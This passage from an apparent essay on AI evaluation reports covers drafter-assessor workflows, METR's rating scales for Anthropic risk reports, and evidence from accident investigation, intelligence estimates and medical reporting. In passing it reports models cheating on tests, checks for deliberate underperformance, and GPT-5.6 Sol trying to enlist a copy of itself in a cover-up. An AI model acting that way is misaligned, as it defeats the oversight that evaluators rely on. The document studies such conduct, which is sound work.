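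Separating assessors from drafting also has a drawback, because they become less familiar with the raw transcripts. Confidentiality makes this worse. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers involved in a model's evaluation can see its outputs. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but under such a rule an assessor or second reader must either join the evaluation team, and lose some independence, or work from whatever the drafter passes on.

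Assessors can read a sample of transcripts, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples for cheating, deliberate underperformance and similar problems every time they run an assessment. How they choose the sample matters a great deal. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 14 of 385 runs involved real cheating. An assessor who read 20 of the 385 at random would have had only a 53% chance of seeing any cheating. An assessor who read five at random from the 27 that METR's monitoring program had flagged would have had a 98% chance.

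An assessor who reads only flagged runs would miss any problems the monitor failed to flag, so the assessor should read some flagged and some unflagged runs. If this takes four hours, each report needs 16 hours of senior staff time, and the organization can produce 30 reports instead of 40. The extra reading seems worth that reduction.

### Drafters make judgments too

The harder objection is that drafting already involves judgment. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's headline time horizon was either 11 hours or 71 hours, depending on how cheating runs were counted.

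Deciding which test condition to put first can matter as much. When US AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet practical biology questions without outside tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. A drafter with room for one sentence on biology could accurately write either that the model fell well short of experts or that it surpassed them. Assessors would start with opposite impressions depending on which sentence they read.

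The choice of comparison models has a similar effect. The institutes compared Sonnet partly with models that had been public for months, because these gave a point of reference for real-world impact. If a drafter had compared Sonnet only with the newest rival, the report would have shown which model ranked higher, but it would have been of little use to an assessor judging what the release would change.

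An organization can reduce the problem by having the drafter propose such choices and the assessor approve or reverse them. The drafter records each excluded run and each comparison model, gives the reason, and shows how the result would change under the obvious alternative. This works only for choices the drafter recognizes as choices. For example, a drafter who has never seen an agent find a leaked password will not think to record that she counted such a run as a success.

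That is one reason to worry about how junior staff learn. METR's research assistants reviewed agents' performance, and many later became researchers. Drafters in a divided workflow would still read transcripts, but someone else would always decide what the results meant for risk. After a few years, the organization might have nobody ready to replace its assessors, even if its drafters were excellent.

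Drafters could instead write trial conclusions that the organization doesn't publish. The assessor writes hers first, to avoid being influenced by the trial version, and then the two discuss the differences. If this takes two hours per report on top of the four for transcripts, the organization can still produce 26 reports with its 480 senior hours. The organization would also build a record of how often each drafter reaches the same conclusion as the assessor, and on which subjects. Agreement would show that a drafter has learned to predict the assessor's conclusions, not necessarily that those conclusions are right.

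Separating drafting from judgment is best suited to tests that an organization repeats with few changes, because experience shows which errors a drafter should look for. Much of the field doesn't currently repeat tests this way. METR, for example, expects a successor to its time horizon suite to be running within 6 to 18 months, and is preparing its first large publication on monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by watching its actions and reasoning. Nobody has a list of the usual mistakes for tests that are still being developed. Experts would do better to write the first few reports on a new test themselves and bring in drafters once the problems start to repeat.

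### How accident investigators divide the work

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, has long kept its factual record separate from its conclusions. Its investigators collect evidence with help from airlines, manufacturers and unions, and place their factual reports in a public docket. Staff then draft an analysis with proposed findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations. In major cases, Board members question the staff at a public meeting, amend the draft and vote on the probable cause. Members who disagree can attach their own statements.

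American law reinforces the separation. In a lawsuit for damages, lawyers may use the investigators' factual reports but not the Board's report, which contains the probable cause.

The investigation of Colgan Air flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009, shows why the last step needs people who are accountable for it. The Board found that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots' performance. Its chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted to name fatigue as a contributing factor, but the other two members thought the evidence was insufficient and outvoted her. All three had the same record, and readers of the report can see where they disagreed.

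This precedent is weaker support for the division of labor than it first appears. The NTSB separates expert analysis from the authority to decide: its drafters are the technical experts, while the Board members are presidential appointees who may know less than the staff about engines or metal fatigue. In the proposed design for AI reports, the drafter may be a beginner, and an expert judges the risk afterward. The British institute's practice of having ministers agree to reports resembles the NTSB more closely, although the Board votes in public.

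Evaluators could more easily copy the way the NTSB handles routine cases. The heads of its investigative offices determine the probable cause of many smaller accidents, and any Board member can ask to bring a case before the full Board. An AI evaluator could let an experienced drafter judge the risk in a routine retest of a slightly changed model, and give any assessor the right to take over the case.

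The NTSB can also compel companies to hand over evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the Hugging Face investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised its authors but criticized OpenAI for giving them access on restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". An evaluator's drafters can only record what the developer lets them see, however well the evaluator separates drafting from judgment.

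### AI models as drafters

Evaluators already use AI models to read test records. In 2025, METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The Evaluation Cards software comes closer to drafting because it generates descriptions of benchmarks automatically. In neither case does an evaluator or laboratory say that AI models draft sections of its own evaluation reports.

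An organization that used an AI drafter could save most of the 1,920 junior hours in the example. It would still need 12 senior hours for each conclusion, and the number of reports it could produce would still depend on how many drafts needed rechecking. Fluent drafts could lead to more rechecking, because a reader can sometimes tell from clumsy writing that the drafter didn't understand the test. The organization would also lose the entry-level work through which people learn to read transcripts.

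An evaluator who uses a model to draft a report would have good reason not to choose the model being tested or a closely related one, because GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enlist another copy of itself in a cover-up. Using a rival company's model avoids that problem, but an evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement may not be allowed to send one developer's confidential transcripts to another.

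## Rating scales for recording expert judgment

No matter who drafts a report, the assessor has to record her judgment in a form that others can compare and challenge. METR does this with a rating scale in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, giving each main claim in Anthropic's argument up to three ratings. One review covers the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D).

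### Three ratings for each claim

The first rating, adequacy of information, covers whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. The second, analytical rigor, covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is realistic about how strong its evidence is. The third, agreement, covers whether METR believes the claim has strong support, from Anthropic's report or elsewhere.

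Adequacy and rigor each have three levels. "Sufficient" means METR found no problems, or only minor ones unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion. "Significant issue(s)" means at least one problem adds meaningful uncertainty but does not overturn the key conclusion. "Critical issue(s)" means at least one problem makes METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR also labels every objection as minor, significant or critical, so readers can see which objections led to a rating. It gives no such definitions for agreement, although that rating comes closest to a risk conclusion.

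METR rated five claims in the updated version of its review, paraphrased below.

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields, with AI research as an early indicator for the others | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated R&D low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
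| The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less sure of the model's limits, its risk reports must become more thorough | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe is very low because Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research. METR agrees that the model has this limit and that the risk is very low, but is uncertain whether the limit is what keeps the risk low. A model that did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results would fall short of full automation if people still chose the research direction, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously.

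Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons biology. METR thinks this is probably true but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in those fields.

METR chose the five claims itself, since Anthropic had not marked any as central. If METR had left out the inference, every entry in the agreement column would have been "Agree".

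### The staff survey

Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The key question was whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest answer covered every probability below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% would therefore have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 45%.

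METR rates this lack of detail as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one. That ranking makes sense because even if 160 employees had ticked the same box, the range would still have been 0% to 50%.

It is also unclear whether employees can judge such things at all. In METR's trial, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools sped them up. METR is especially skeptical that people can estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities when they have not used it much.

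The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told employees that it was a main input on ruling in or out ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that would have called for stricter safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers this framing a minor issue, and says the same of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

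METR recommends adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It also wants more respondents, neutral wording, and a record of how long each person had used the model. A drafter could build all of this into a standard survey form, which would give the next assessor better evidence to judge.

### What a single box would hide

METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which helped but were not enough. If METR had seen only the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

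If METR had recorded its judgment in a single pass-or-fail box, a pass would have encouraged Anthropic to reuse the same survey on a stronger model, and a fail would have led a regulator to think that METR considered Opus 4.6 dangerous.

The three ratings are much better, but they can still mislead. For the claim that catastrophic risk is very low, METR rates adequacy of information as "Sufficient", but just below the table it calls the evidence "inadequate". These are consistent because the rating covers only how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence. Still, a drafter who copied "adequacy of information: sufficient" into a briefing would give most readers the wrong idea. "Clarity of evidence" would be a safer heading.

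Two of METR's reviews also differ in a way that the scale does not show. METR first used the scale in October 2025, on Anthropic's report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It rated 16 claims, including one for each of nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models. The middle level was then called "Non-critical", a more reassuring name for almost the same definition. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion and gave it the middle rating for both rigor and adequacy.

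In 2025, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was rigorous enough to support the conclusion, but in 2026 it did not. Yet the main conclusion has two middle ratings in the 2025 table and only one in the 2026 table, so anyone who compared only those rows would think the later argument was stronger.

The severity of an issue also depends on what the reviewer already knows. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. The survey's flaws, rated "significant" for a model that had been public for months, could therefore be "critical" for an unreleased one. Developers most need a review before release, when there is no record of public use.

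METR had relied on evidence from public use before. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

A form could solve much of this by asking experts to rate their agreement twice, once based on the developer's evidence alone and once based on all the evidence. The entries for the February report would be as follows.

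| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D is very low |
| Agreement on Anthropic's risk report alone | Probably disagree |
| Agreement on all evidence | Agree |
| Evidence that made the difference | METR's tests, months of public use |
| Would that evidence exist before a release? | The tests could, the public use could not |

METR states nearly all of this in its text. The form would put it where a hurried reader looks first.

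### How a correction changed a rating

In its original review, METR reported a significant issue with the adequacy of information because Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a no. In the updated version, METR reported no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence because it expected Anthropic to correct the summary. METR suggested writing that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

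The correction did not change the survey data, METR's doubts about Anthropic's reasoning, or METR's agreement that the risk was very low. With separate ratings, the improvement appears only in the category it belongs to, whereas a single overall grade would have required METR to decide whether describing weak evidence more honestly deserved a better mark.

METR also removed a minor issue from the updated version. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, but Anthropic's report omitted that word, which slightly overstated the result. After both removals, four significant and three minor issues remained.

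One weakness of the updated version is that METR rated a text that Anthropic had not yet published. METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion, and it recommends that people read the original. Still, publishing both versions is more open than what METR did in 2025, when it disclosed only in a footnote that an earlier draft of its review had listed six significant and 17 minor issues, compared with three and nine in the published review. Readers could see that Anthropic's report had improved but not which problems Anthropic had fixed.

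### Nine weeks and a veto

METR published the review on May 8, 2026, 63 days after it received Anthropic's confidential material. It took 19 of those days to list its disagreements. The other 44 went to drafting, exchanges with Anthropic and clearance, including 11 days between the finished versions and publication. These are calendar days, not hours worked, but they suggest that a faster way of recording judgments would have shortened the process only a little.

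METR notes that its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was by then Anthropic's most capable model. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company already had models of that class in February. The review's criticism of Anthropic's method was still useful for later models, but it came too late to inform decisions about the newest one.

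Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove sensitive information from it, but did neither. The veto is the greater threat to independence, because if developers block only harsh reviews, the published ones will make them look better than they are. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would have noticed if no review appeared. METR did publish an unfavorable assessment, though readers can't know whether the veto made it more cautious. METR said in the review that it wanted to limit developers to redactions in future.

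### The reviews of the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026. It covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as reported in ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Readers can't tell from the labels alone whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

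METR reviewed two sections of the report under different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could still veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during clearance. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that appears to refer to this review says it questions the method but affirms that the risk is low, which would again be a split verdict from METR.

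METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again concerns automated research. In the first sentence of the summary, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thinks it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Here too, a pass-or-fail box could not have recorded both judgments, because a model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low. METR published the review 113 days after July 15, which is slow for an early warning.

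This time METR had far more access, as part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

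In the spring, Anthropic had a veto but removed nothing, so readers could follow METR's reasoning. METR had much more access in the autumn, but it could publish much less of what it saw. When the analysis is confidential, a rating for analytical rigor is hard to dispute, and readers have to rely more on the reviewer's reputation.

METR now opens such documents with a standard statement about redactions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with four companies, includes one saying that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A drafter can prepare most of that statement, but only an assessor can say whether a missing fact was important.

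### Fixed words for probability

"Plausible" could mean a 10% chance to one reader and 60% to another. METR avoids this problem elsewhere in the November study by giving numbers. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

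In 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the sentence.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires intelligence analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgments, much as an evaluation report should separate findings from risk conclusions. It also defines seven expressions of probability.

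| Expression | Range |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey covers the first three expressions and half of the fourth.

The directive distinguishes an analyst's confidence from the probability of the event, and forbids stating both in one sentence. An analyst might write that an attack is unlikely, then explain in another sentence that her confidence is low because she has only one source. METR's split verdict on Opus 4.6 would fit this pattern, with the low risk in one sentence and the dependence on outside evidence in the next.

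Fixed ranges also let readers check how claims combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two rated "unlikely" and two rated "somewhat unlikely", a phrase that the directive does not include.

Suppose that the odds of such misalignment start out even, and that each of two pieces of evidence would by itself lower the probability to 30%, which the directive calls "unlikely". Odds of 3 to 7 correspond to 30%. If the two pieces are independent, the odds multiply:

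(3/7) × (3/7) = 9/49

This is a probability of about 16%, or "very unlikely". But if both pieces depend on the same tests, and the model recognized those tests, the second piece adds nothing and the probability stays at 30%. Without numbers, two experts could accept every supporting claim and not notice that they disagreed about whether the evidence was independent.

The directive's scale would fit catastrophes poorly, though, because its lowest range goes up to 5%, and few people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe very low. A scale for these risks would need several levels below 1%. The objection is that nobody has the data to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, so the numbers would look more precise than they are. That is a fair reason to give wide ranges, but a word without a range is no more accurate and makes the imprecision harder to see.

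### Whether readers understand the words

Publishing a table of definitions does little to make readers interpret the words as defined. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's expressions on 924 people online. Participants saw the words alone, the words with the full table available on a click, the words with each range shown on hovering, or the words followed by their ranges in brackets. On average, 32% of interpretations matched the directive when people saw the words alone, compared with 66% when the ranges were in brackets. The click and hover formats brought no substantial improvement over the words alone.

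Even when people could see the numbers, their interpretations fell outside the official range about a third of the time. Officials who read such reports every week may do better, though Kent's colleagues were also experts.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested similar expressions from climate reports on members of the public in 24 countries, and found that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. If this carries over to AI, readers will think a "very unlikely" harm is more probable than the assessor meant, and a "very likely" one less probable. Adding numbers to the words also helped in that study. A report template should therefore require the numerical range beside the word every time, and a drafter can easily check that it is there.

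### How medicine grades evidence

Panels that write medical guidelines often have to give advice based on weak studies. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group began developing in 2000. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome, such as strokes or deaths, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find a risk of bias, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that some results went unpublished. They can raise it in a few cases, such as when the effect is very large.

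Several of METR's objections fit GRADE's categories, although GRADE was not designed for staff surveys. The survey's framing and the selective follow-ups create a risk of bias. Using AI research to draw conclusions about biology makes the evidence indirect, and an answer that covers everything below 50% is imprecise. Fixed categories like these would make objections easier to compare across reviews and reviewers less likely to forget one.

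GRADE also differs from METR's scale in that it rates the certainty of all the evidence on an outcome, while METR's ratings for rigor and adequacy cover one developer's report. A guideline panel using GRADE would have rated the certainty of the survey, METR's own tests, and the record of public use taken together.

Panels rate the strength of their recommendation separately, so they can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for instance when a patient will probably die without it. GRADE's developers advise against this in most situations, but Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that more than half of the strong recommendations in the World Health Organization guidelines they examined were based on evidence of low or very low certainty. Evaluators who can write "Agree" next to a list of significant issues can easily overuse that freedom too, so they should have to name the evidence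 that justifies the rating.

There is some evidence that a structured scale makes experts more consistent. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked methodology students and members of the GRADE working group to rate the same evidence with and without GRADE. Agreement between raters was about 0.3 without it and about 0.7 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the participants had more training than most reviewers, several of the researchers had helped develop GRADE, and agreement between raters does not show that their ratings are correct.

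METR's reviews give one joint rating for each claim, so readers can't tell how closely its experts would agree. METR could measure this by having two reviewers rate the same claims separately before discussing them, and could publish both sets of ratings.

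## Evidence from medicine on templates, drafts and expert review

No published study appears to have measured whether a template makes AI evaluation reports better or faster to write, or what happens when one person drafts them and another judges the risk. The closest work is on other AI documents, and much of it is proposals and opinions. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary format, which it describes as preliminary. Ghosh and colleagues refined their Evaluation Cards through interviews. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024), eight AI practitioners and five compliance experts rated a new template as more complete than an existing one, but people who like a template can still make mistakes when they fill it in.

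In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), each participant read a short card about one AI system and a full report about another, and after each wrote an email for or against using the system. This tested how readers use a document whose contents someone else chose. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues studied the people who write the documentation. They built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in a model card, a standard description of a model. In a test with 16 people, participants thought more deliberately about ethical concerns when they had the tool. Bhat and colleagues also examined published cards and found that most teams used the name "model card" without providing meaningful documentation. Hugging Face, for instance, labeled every model's description file a model card without checking its contents.

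Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers have randomly assigned some writers to use a template and others to do without.

### Checklists and complete reports

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for articles about randomized trials, first published in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarizes a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, for Cochrane, an organization that collects and weighs medical evidence. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of these differences were statistically significant. The share of articles that properly explained how the researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments secret was 81% higher in endorsing journals. The two groups of journals did not differ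 on descriptions of the treatment itself.

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment, so the endorsing journals may simply have had stricter editors. A journal could also count as endorsing CONSORT if it only recommended it in its instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues still considered reporting inadequate in the endorsing journals. All three members of CONSORT's executive were on the review team.

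Three later trials randomly assigned the help that writers received. The trials scored completeness on different scales, so scores can be compared only within each row.

| Trial | Writers | Help | Analyzed | Completeness with and without | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Master's and doctoral students | Prompts and examples above each text box | 41 methods sections | 7.1 and 5.0 out of 10 | 2.1 (1.5 to 2.7) |
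| Hopewell and colleagues | Authors revising articles for journals | Customized checklist | 197 articles | 51% and 47% | 4 points (−2 to 10) |
| Struthers and colleagues | Authors starting an article | Template sent by email | 37 articles | 57% and 50% | 7 points (−5 to 18) |

In *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) gave each of 41 students the plan of a real trial and four hours to write six parts of the methods section, a task that closely resembled a drafter's. The tool, COBWEB, offered prompts for three parts chosen at random. Only seven of the students had written about a trial before, but the parts that the students wrote with prompts were more complete than the articles that experienced researchers had published on the same trials in leading journals.

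The prompts helped most where students didn't realize what they had to report. Scores for describing the trial's design rose from 2.7 to 8.1, while scores for describing its outcomes barely changed, from 6.4 to 6.1. Students also got credit for stating that a detail was missing from the plan, and the same rule could be used in a template for AI evaluations.

The scoring favored the tool because Barnes and colleagues looked for much the same items that the prompts listed. They did not test readability, and they say the fuller sections may have been harder to read.

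*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT)* (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which editors at 46 journals asked authors to use the tool when revising their articles. The trial was smaller than planned, but the upper end of the confidence interval was a 10-point improvement, below the 15 points the trial was designed to detect. A checklist introduced after an article has been written probably comes too late to help much.

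CONSORT has extra checklists for particular kinds of trial, and almost a quarter of authors in WebCONSORT picked one they didn't need or missed one they did. Cobo and González (2016) point out in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results* that about a third of the manuscripts journal staff sent to the study weren't randomized trials, despite clear instructions. An evaluator with separate templates for hacking tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies would need someone who can tell which one applies.

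Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent one group of authors a template early, with headings and items already in place, and gave the control group advice on which checklist to use. Only 37 of the 130 authors delivered an article that the researchers could analyze, so the result is compatible with a slight harm or a large benefit.

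COBWEB is probably the best guide of the three for an evaluator, because an evaluator can require its drafters to use a template, as Barnes and colleagues did in their writing sessions. Struthers and colleagues could only email theirs and could not require its use. STREAM's fill-in template resembles COBWEB's prompts, and McCaslin and colleagues mark in gray the passages that not every report needs.

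Struthers and colleagues also had specialists review each article they received, and sent its author a list of missing or unclear items. Nineteen authors answered a later survey, and all 18 who had received the list before submitting to a journal said they had changed their article because of it. This evidence is self-reported and has no comparison group, but it fits the researchers' reading of earlier trials, in which individual feedback looked more promising than checklists alone. The feedback took a lot of time to produce because two specialists scored each article separately, then needed at least an hour on average to settle their disagreements about what counted as complete.

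### Structured radiology reports

A complete report can still be wrong. Radiologists have studied accuracy more directly because they can compare a report with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (2009), Johnson, Chen and colleagues tested 34 residents (doctors training in a specialty). All of them first dictated reports on the same 25 brain scans in their own words. Four months later, 16 dictated reports on the scans again, while the other 18 used software that turned menu choices into standard sentences.

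| Score out of 100 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Accuracy, dictation then menus | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Completeness, dictation both times | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Completeness, dictation then menus | 68.7 | 54.3 |

Relative to the change in the other group, the menus lowered accuracy by about four points and completeness by 18. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009) reports that the residents viewed the scans along with a video in which a staff physician gave her interpretation. They only had to write up a judgment the expert had already made, and the menus made that harder.

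The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports* adds that the menus included every feature that counted toward the score. Residents complained that the software was slow and that they could not include what they wanted, although six of the eight survey respondents liked the idea of structured reports. Johnson recorded the videos and graded the reports herself, and she could probably recognize the software's standard sentences. The study also tested only one product, whose maker later disappeared.

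Later studies have mostly favored structured reports. In *Impact of structured reporting on developing head and neck ultrasound skills*, 58 medical students wrote structured and free-text reports on images of three common conditions. Their structured reports were 97.7% complete, compared with 53.5% for their free-text reports. *The influence of structured reporting*, also on head and neck ultrasound, found even larger differences. Structured reports were 72.4% complete and 77.3% accurate, compared with 20.5% and 12.5% for free-text reports. The free-text accuracy is so low that the writers may have lost most of their points for leaving out details rather than getting them wrong.

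These results are compatible with Johnson's. A template can remind a beginner what to look for, but Johnson's residents had less to gain from reminders because they had attended a briefing on what a good report contains and had just heard an expert's interpretation. Their software also restricted what they could write. *The role of structured reporting and structured operation planning* mentions the complaint that too rigid a structure hinders experienced readers, and notes that newer templates are more flexible.

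This evidence favors giving AI evaluators headings and prompts with room for free text, rather than menus of approved sentences. The o1 report had no heading for its cyber specialists' opinions, and a menu would have left even less room for them.

There is less evidence on time, but it is encouraging. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, a study of leg artery scans, structured reports took about as long to produce overall as free-text ones, but supervising radiologists spent significantly less time reviewing and editing them. Two experienced supervisors also judged residents' structured reports to be more accurate. The proposed division of labor is meant to save expert time, so a template could be worthwhile even if it saved drafters no time.

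Readers usually prefer structured reports too. Health Imaging's *Radiology* describes a comparison in which physicians rated the clarity of structured reports at 8.25 on average and conventional reports at 7.45. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, 15 of 18 radiologists called a structured report "very clear", while only one said the same of the free-text version. But those 18 were on the panel that developed the template. Preference is also weak evidence of quality, because a report can be easy to read and still give the wrong diagnosis.

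### How often seniors correct juniors

In many teaching hospitals, residents interpret scans alone at night and write preliminary reports. Attending radiologists, who are qualified specialists, review these reports the next morning, as *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents* describes. Unlike the drafter in the proposed design, the resident also interprets the images. She can miss something visible (a perceptual error) or see it and draw the wrong conclusion (an interpretive error).

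*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 scans from 21 overnight shifts. Consultants disagreed with the resident on 144 of them, or 14.5%. Most of the disagreements were minor, but 56 (5.6% of scans) affected how doctors should treat the patient, and 18 (1.8%) were major.

Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, found a rate nearly 40 times lower than 5.6%. Among 18,185 images read over six months at a Toronto hospital, emergency physicians flagged 28 trainee reports with clinically significant errors, or about 0.15%. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Friedman and colleagues counted only errors that a busy emergency physician noticed, thought important and reported, while the consultants' disagreements came from a review of all 993 scans. An evaluator that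 counted only the errors outsiders complained about would likewise underestimate how often its drafters made mistakes.

Corrections can also come too late. In Toronto, the revised diagnosis took 8.6 hours on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had already left the emergency department. The same problem could arise if an AI evaluator gives a developer draft findings before a release and corrects them afterward.

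Even the low rates for single scans add up in a long report. Suppose that an AI evaluation report contains 30 findings, each with a 1.8% chance of a major mistake, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that the report has at least one is

1 − 0.982³⁰ ≈ 0.42

So 42% of such reports would contain a major mistake, even though each finding has a more than 98% chance of being free of one. The example uses made-up assumptions that each report has 30 findings and that errors are independent, and nobody knows the real error rate for AI evaluations.

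Some radiologists now start from drafts written by AI. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited either a standard template or a draft from GPT-4. The researchers planted one to three errors in the drafts for half of the cases. The drafts cut the average time per report from 573 to 435 seconds. The difference in clinically important errors was not statistically significant, but with only three radiologists, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase.

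*From Bench to Bedside* (2025) comes closer to the proposed division of labor. For each patient, two junior radiologists wrote separate reports, one starting from an AI draft, and a senior radiologist revised and finalized the reports. At least three of the expert judges preferred the AI-assisted junior's report in 52.7% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the AI improved the juniors' drafts, but it doesn't show how many errors the senior missed.

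### When the suggestion is wrong

A reviewer who sees someone else's answer first may stick to it. When the answer comes from a machine, researchers call this automation bias, which they first described in aviation.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for them. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

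| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
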